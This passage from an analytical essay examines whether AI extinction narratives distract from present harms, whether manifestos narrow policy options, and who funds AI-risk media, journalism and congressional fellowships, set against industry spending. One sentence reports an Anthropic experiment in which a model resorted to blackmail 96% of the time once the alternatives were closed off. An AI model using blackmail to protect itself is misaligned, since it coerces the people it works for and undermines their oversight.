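Some researchers who work on bias and surveillance think stories about extinction do harm by drawing officials' attention away from those problems. Other critics say dramatic stories narrow the remedies governments consider, or that a few wealthy donors pay for AI-risk media as a form of advocacy. Opponents of the campaign against "killer robots" also complained earlier of Hollywood fear-mongering, but the argument about AI in general involves much more money.

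### Extinction stories and present harms

In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a philosopher's reply, defends such talk by arguing that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. That is a good reason for officials to give extinction some attention, but it doesn't establish how much they should give it, or what they should neglect to make time for it.

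In September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon's warning on X, the same complaint appeared in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026). Lennard argued that presenting a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leaves out data centres and military AI, while technology executives get very rich.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether such stories distract the public. The experiments ran in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.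 The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that writing style would not differ between groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. If extinction stories distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

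The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. Their effects on ratings of immediate harms were less consistent.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
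| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look significant by chance. The adjusted p-values account for this, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

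The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just missed that threshold. Study 3 was larger and found no such fall, but it had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain. In Study 1, the extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. That fits the argument of *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary that discusses the experiments.

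People in Study 3 also thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. In a University of Zurich announcement, Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

That advice is easier for the public to follow than for officials, whose time is limited. If a committee has time for ten hearings on AI and holds four on loss of control, only six remain for other AI topics, unless alarm about AI leads it to add more. A senator could be as worried about biased hiring software as ever and still drop the hearing on it. Hoes and Gilardi measured what members of the public thought after reading a few headlines, so their results don't show how officials divide their time. To find that out, researchers would have to count hearings, staff and budgets by subject before and after a wave of warnings.

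Events in 2026 could support either side. Bernie Sanders moved from data centres and worker protection to sponsoring a ban on superintelligence, which looks like one concern replacing another. But Greg Casar, the ban's other sponsor, was also promoting data privacy and a tax on AI. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute works on both kinds of harm. It studies loss of control and deception by AI models, as well as misuse and bias (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025, *The Stories We Govern By*).

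Campaigners who worry about extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. The Future of Life Institute, known for its warnings about extinction, seems to have reached a similar conclusion. It spent $8 million on advertisements for AI regulation in which a mother talked about her child's suicide, according to *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI", 2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

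Economic, social and environmental harm also got more coverage than extinction in AI news in the six countries that Allaham and colleagues studied.

Critics have a stronger case when they say that a vivid story can leave out important details. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the stories in books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. Many headlines about an Anthropic experiment reported that a model had resorted to blackmail 96% of the time but, as 虎嗅网 points out, often omitted that the researchers had deliberately closed off every acceptable alternative. Senator Chris Murphy's mistaken post about chemistry also left out an important detail, the training data. An official who hears only the dramatic part may take the danger seriously but prepare for the wrong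 failure.

### Do dramatic stories narrow the remedies?

Oldenburg and Papyshev focus on how stories affect which policies people can imagine. They use the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a vision of a desirable future that a group shares, that institutions have adopted, and that depends on advances in science and technology. In their view, such visions contain predictions about a technology, but they also make some policies seem necessary and others pointless.

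Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifestos. One is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity unless governments stop its development. Another is by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible. The third is from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies how AI harms marginalised people. They looked at how each manifesto describes the future, the present social order, the role of science, and people's power to change what happens.

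MIRI wants a global "off switch" for the development of superintelligence. Andreessen trusts markets and treats regulators as obstacles. DAIR wants the communities that AI affects to help design it and defends the right not to build a harmful system.

According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, all three treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the remedy each proposes. MIRI presents a choice between a halt and extinction, Andreessen between free markets and stagnation, and DAIR between a radical change in who holds power and worsening inequality. An official who accepts any of these may overlook smaller measures, such as a pilot scheme or a procedure for compensating people whom AI has harmed. Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer governments to try rules on a small scale, record what goes wrong and revise the rules.

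Their reading is least convincing for DAIR, which insists that people can reshape AI or refuse it. Almost every warning also takes the form "this will happen unless you act", which isn't the same as believing that the future is fixed. Their approach also depends on learning from accidents, which works only if somebody survives them. They raise this objection themselves but only partly answer it.

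They then look for similar assumptions in government policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order placed duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, treating computing power as a measure of danger. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into risk categories in advance, so it may miss harm from a use that lawmakers considered safe.

These resemblances don't show that a manifesto influenced a law. MIRI's text dates from 2025, after both the order and the Act, so it can only represent older versions of the same ideas. The executive order also dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs, so the computing threshold evidently didn't displace other concerns. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, and they suggest that future researchers interview the people involved.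 They chose one text per camp, none of them a film or podcast.

After months of alarming news in 2026, members of Congress made proposals ranging from voluntary guidelines to a permanent ban on superintelligence. If the news had narrowed their choices, we would expect them to agree more about what to do.

Optimistic stories can limit choices too. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 comparison which found that the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. A government that believes this will probably discuss how to keep up with other countries before it asks whether its police, for example, should use AI at all. In his January 2025 executive order on AI, President Trump said that the United States must "act decisively to retain global leadership".

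News coverage of AI has often started from what companies were doing. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of Oxford University found in 2018 that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. A reporter who begins with a product launch is likely to ask whether the product works and who will buy it, and less likely to ask whether anyone should build it. The researchers also found that right-leaning outlets stressed investment, automation and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. Allaham and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which business newspapers were generally more favourable to AI than national ones.

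The balance may have changed after ChatGPT came out, since Hoes and Gilardi cite later research on British headlines as evidence of alarmist coverage. These studies have the same weakness as the comparison of manifestos, because they examine what people published, not whether an official dropped an option after reading it.

### Who pays for the warnings?

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, blamed Americans' distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and estimates that a few donors have spent more than $1 billion on the existential risk from AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) names them as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted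 of fraud. All four have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made preventing human extinction one of its priorities.

Sacks pointed to a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and blamed "propaganda money" for the American figure. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise technology companies and the government. The $1 billion also paid for work to study and reduce the risk, so not all of it went to publicity.

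Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg another reason to doubt Sacks's theory. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers that the billionaires talk about. The results from Zurich support him. If donors had manufactured the public's fears, we would expect extinction to be more prominent among them.

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mainly through Open Philanthropy, which Weiss-Blatt considers by far the largest of these funders. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI has enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on them. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving that month. Its chief executive later said that the label "effective altruism" has "a lot of baggage at this point", according to The Next Web.

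Some works' funders are easier to identify than others. The Future of Life Institute paid for *Slaughterbots* and makes its own podcast, and the European Union funded the UN's podcast on responsible AI. The YouTube channel AI in Context belongs to 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit that Open Philanthropy has supported for years. The talk of foundation money that circulated when *The AI Doc* reached Netflix is poor evidence of who paid for the film and doesn't show what any backer could demand.

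Knowing who paid also doesn't tell us who controlled the content. The institute had as much control over *Slaughterbots* as any producer, but it disclosed its role, so viewers could judge the film as advocacy. In a September 2026 video, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said a lobbying organisation had offered her a large fee to say that AI would destroy humanity, but wouldn't tell her who was providing the money. According to 虎嗅网, the script already specified which papers she should cite and how frightened she should look, and she refused the offer. This is one person's account and the funder remains unknown, but such a deal would have given the funder control without the audience's knowledge.

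### Paying reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms. It has placed fellows at newsrooms including Time, Bloomberg, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the center's donors have included Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and says the fellows amplify their donors' concerns. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the donors by year.

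The arrangement led OpenAI to complain to NBC News in autumn 2025. A Tarbell fellow there had reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it, and one group mentioned in the story, the Future of Life Institute, had helped to fund Tarbell. OpenAI didn't object to the reporting itself. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that NBC added a disclosure after the complaint without announcing it.

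Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said the centre never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles". Coefficient Giving said it had no part in coverage decisions, and people familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company said the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows. Tani found no evidence against these claims and noted that some fellows' stories had been positive about AI or critical of Anthropic. He still thought editors should hesitate to take reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. His employer, Semafor, had taken a fellow that year and ended the agreement within weeks, without publishing any of the fellow's work.

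NBC's mistake was not telling readers about a connection they would have wanted to know about. Tarbell's publication Transformer handles this better. In its *Editorial standards and ethics*, Transformer names Coefficient Giving as its main funder and says that it keeps its editorial independence.

Even a funder that never reads a draft has some influence on coverage, because it chooses which jobs to fund. A newsroom that gets a free reporter to cover AI will run more stories about it, and people who apply for AI reporting fellowships probably worry about the subject more than most. Researchers could test this by comparing fellows' stories with those of other technology reporters in the same newsrooms.

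### Paying advisers in Washington

Donors can influence officials more directly than through the media, by funding their staff. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised where some of them worked. Chuck Schumer was leading the Senate's work on AI, and the three senators closest to him on the subject each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such salaries, but critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner.

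The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical knowledge and places them for a year or two. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), saying that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts choose the work, and refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes. Some fellows worked on subjects unrelated to extinction risk, such as auditing AI tools for fairness, and one helped run a federal programme of free Covid tests.

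The funding was public, although Lazzaro called the influence covert. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, has a page titled *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* that lists $2,869,940 for that year's fellows and describes their work as concerning AI or biosecurity. But a voter reading about a senator's bill would have had little reason to look there.

Horizon can influence an office without giving instructions, much as Tarbell can influence a newsroom. A senator who gets free help with AI is likely to do more about AI. Blumenthal sponsored a bill with Josh Hawley on evaluating AI systems, but that was two years later, and there is no sign that the fellow was involved. If anything has changed how senators divide their time, somebody who works in the office every day is a more likely cause than a film.

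Some other groups were less open about their funding. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that anonymous donors from technology and finance had paid to start the AI Policy Institute. The institute had already met two dozen lawmakers, and news outlets including Axios and Vox had covered its research and polls.

### What industry spends

Technology companies also pay for lobbying, newsrooms and online creators. Build American AI, which opposes regulation, offers creators $5,000 for each optimistic post, 虎嗅网 reports. OpenAI and Microsoft have supported local news organisations such as The Seattle Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). That money pays for newsroom staff who use AI rather than reporters who cover it, but an editor may still be reluctant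 to offend a company that funds a colleague's job. The figure for Horizon below comes from Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

| Who pays | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | More than $330 million by October 2023 | Preventing harm from future AI, including technical research |
| Good Ventures | $11.8 million in 2023 | The Horizon Institute |
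| Future of Life Institute | $8 million | Advertisements for AI regulation |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Nearly $69 million in 2022 | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | $10 million, half of it in credits for their products | AI projects in local newsrooms |
| Backers of Build American AI | More than $140 million | Political spending |

These sums cover different years and purposes, so adding up each side would be misleading. The five companies lobby on tax and competition as well as AI, and much of Open Philanthropy's money goes to scientists. But the table is evidence against Sacks's portrayal of a debate that only one side has paid to influence.

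The size of a budget also matters less if officials know who is paying. A senator who meets a Google lobbyist can discount the argument accordingly. Someone who watches a physicist's video or reads a news story can't do that unless the physicist or newsroom discloses the funding, so a small undisclosed payment may mislead people more than a large lobbying budget.
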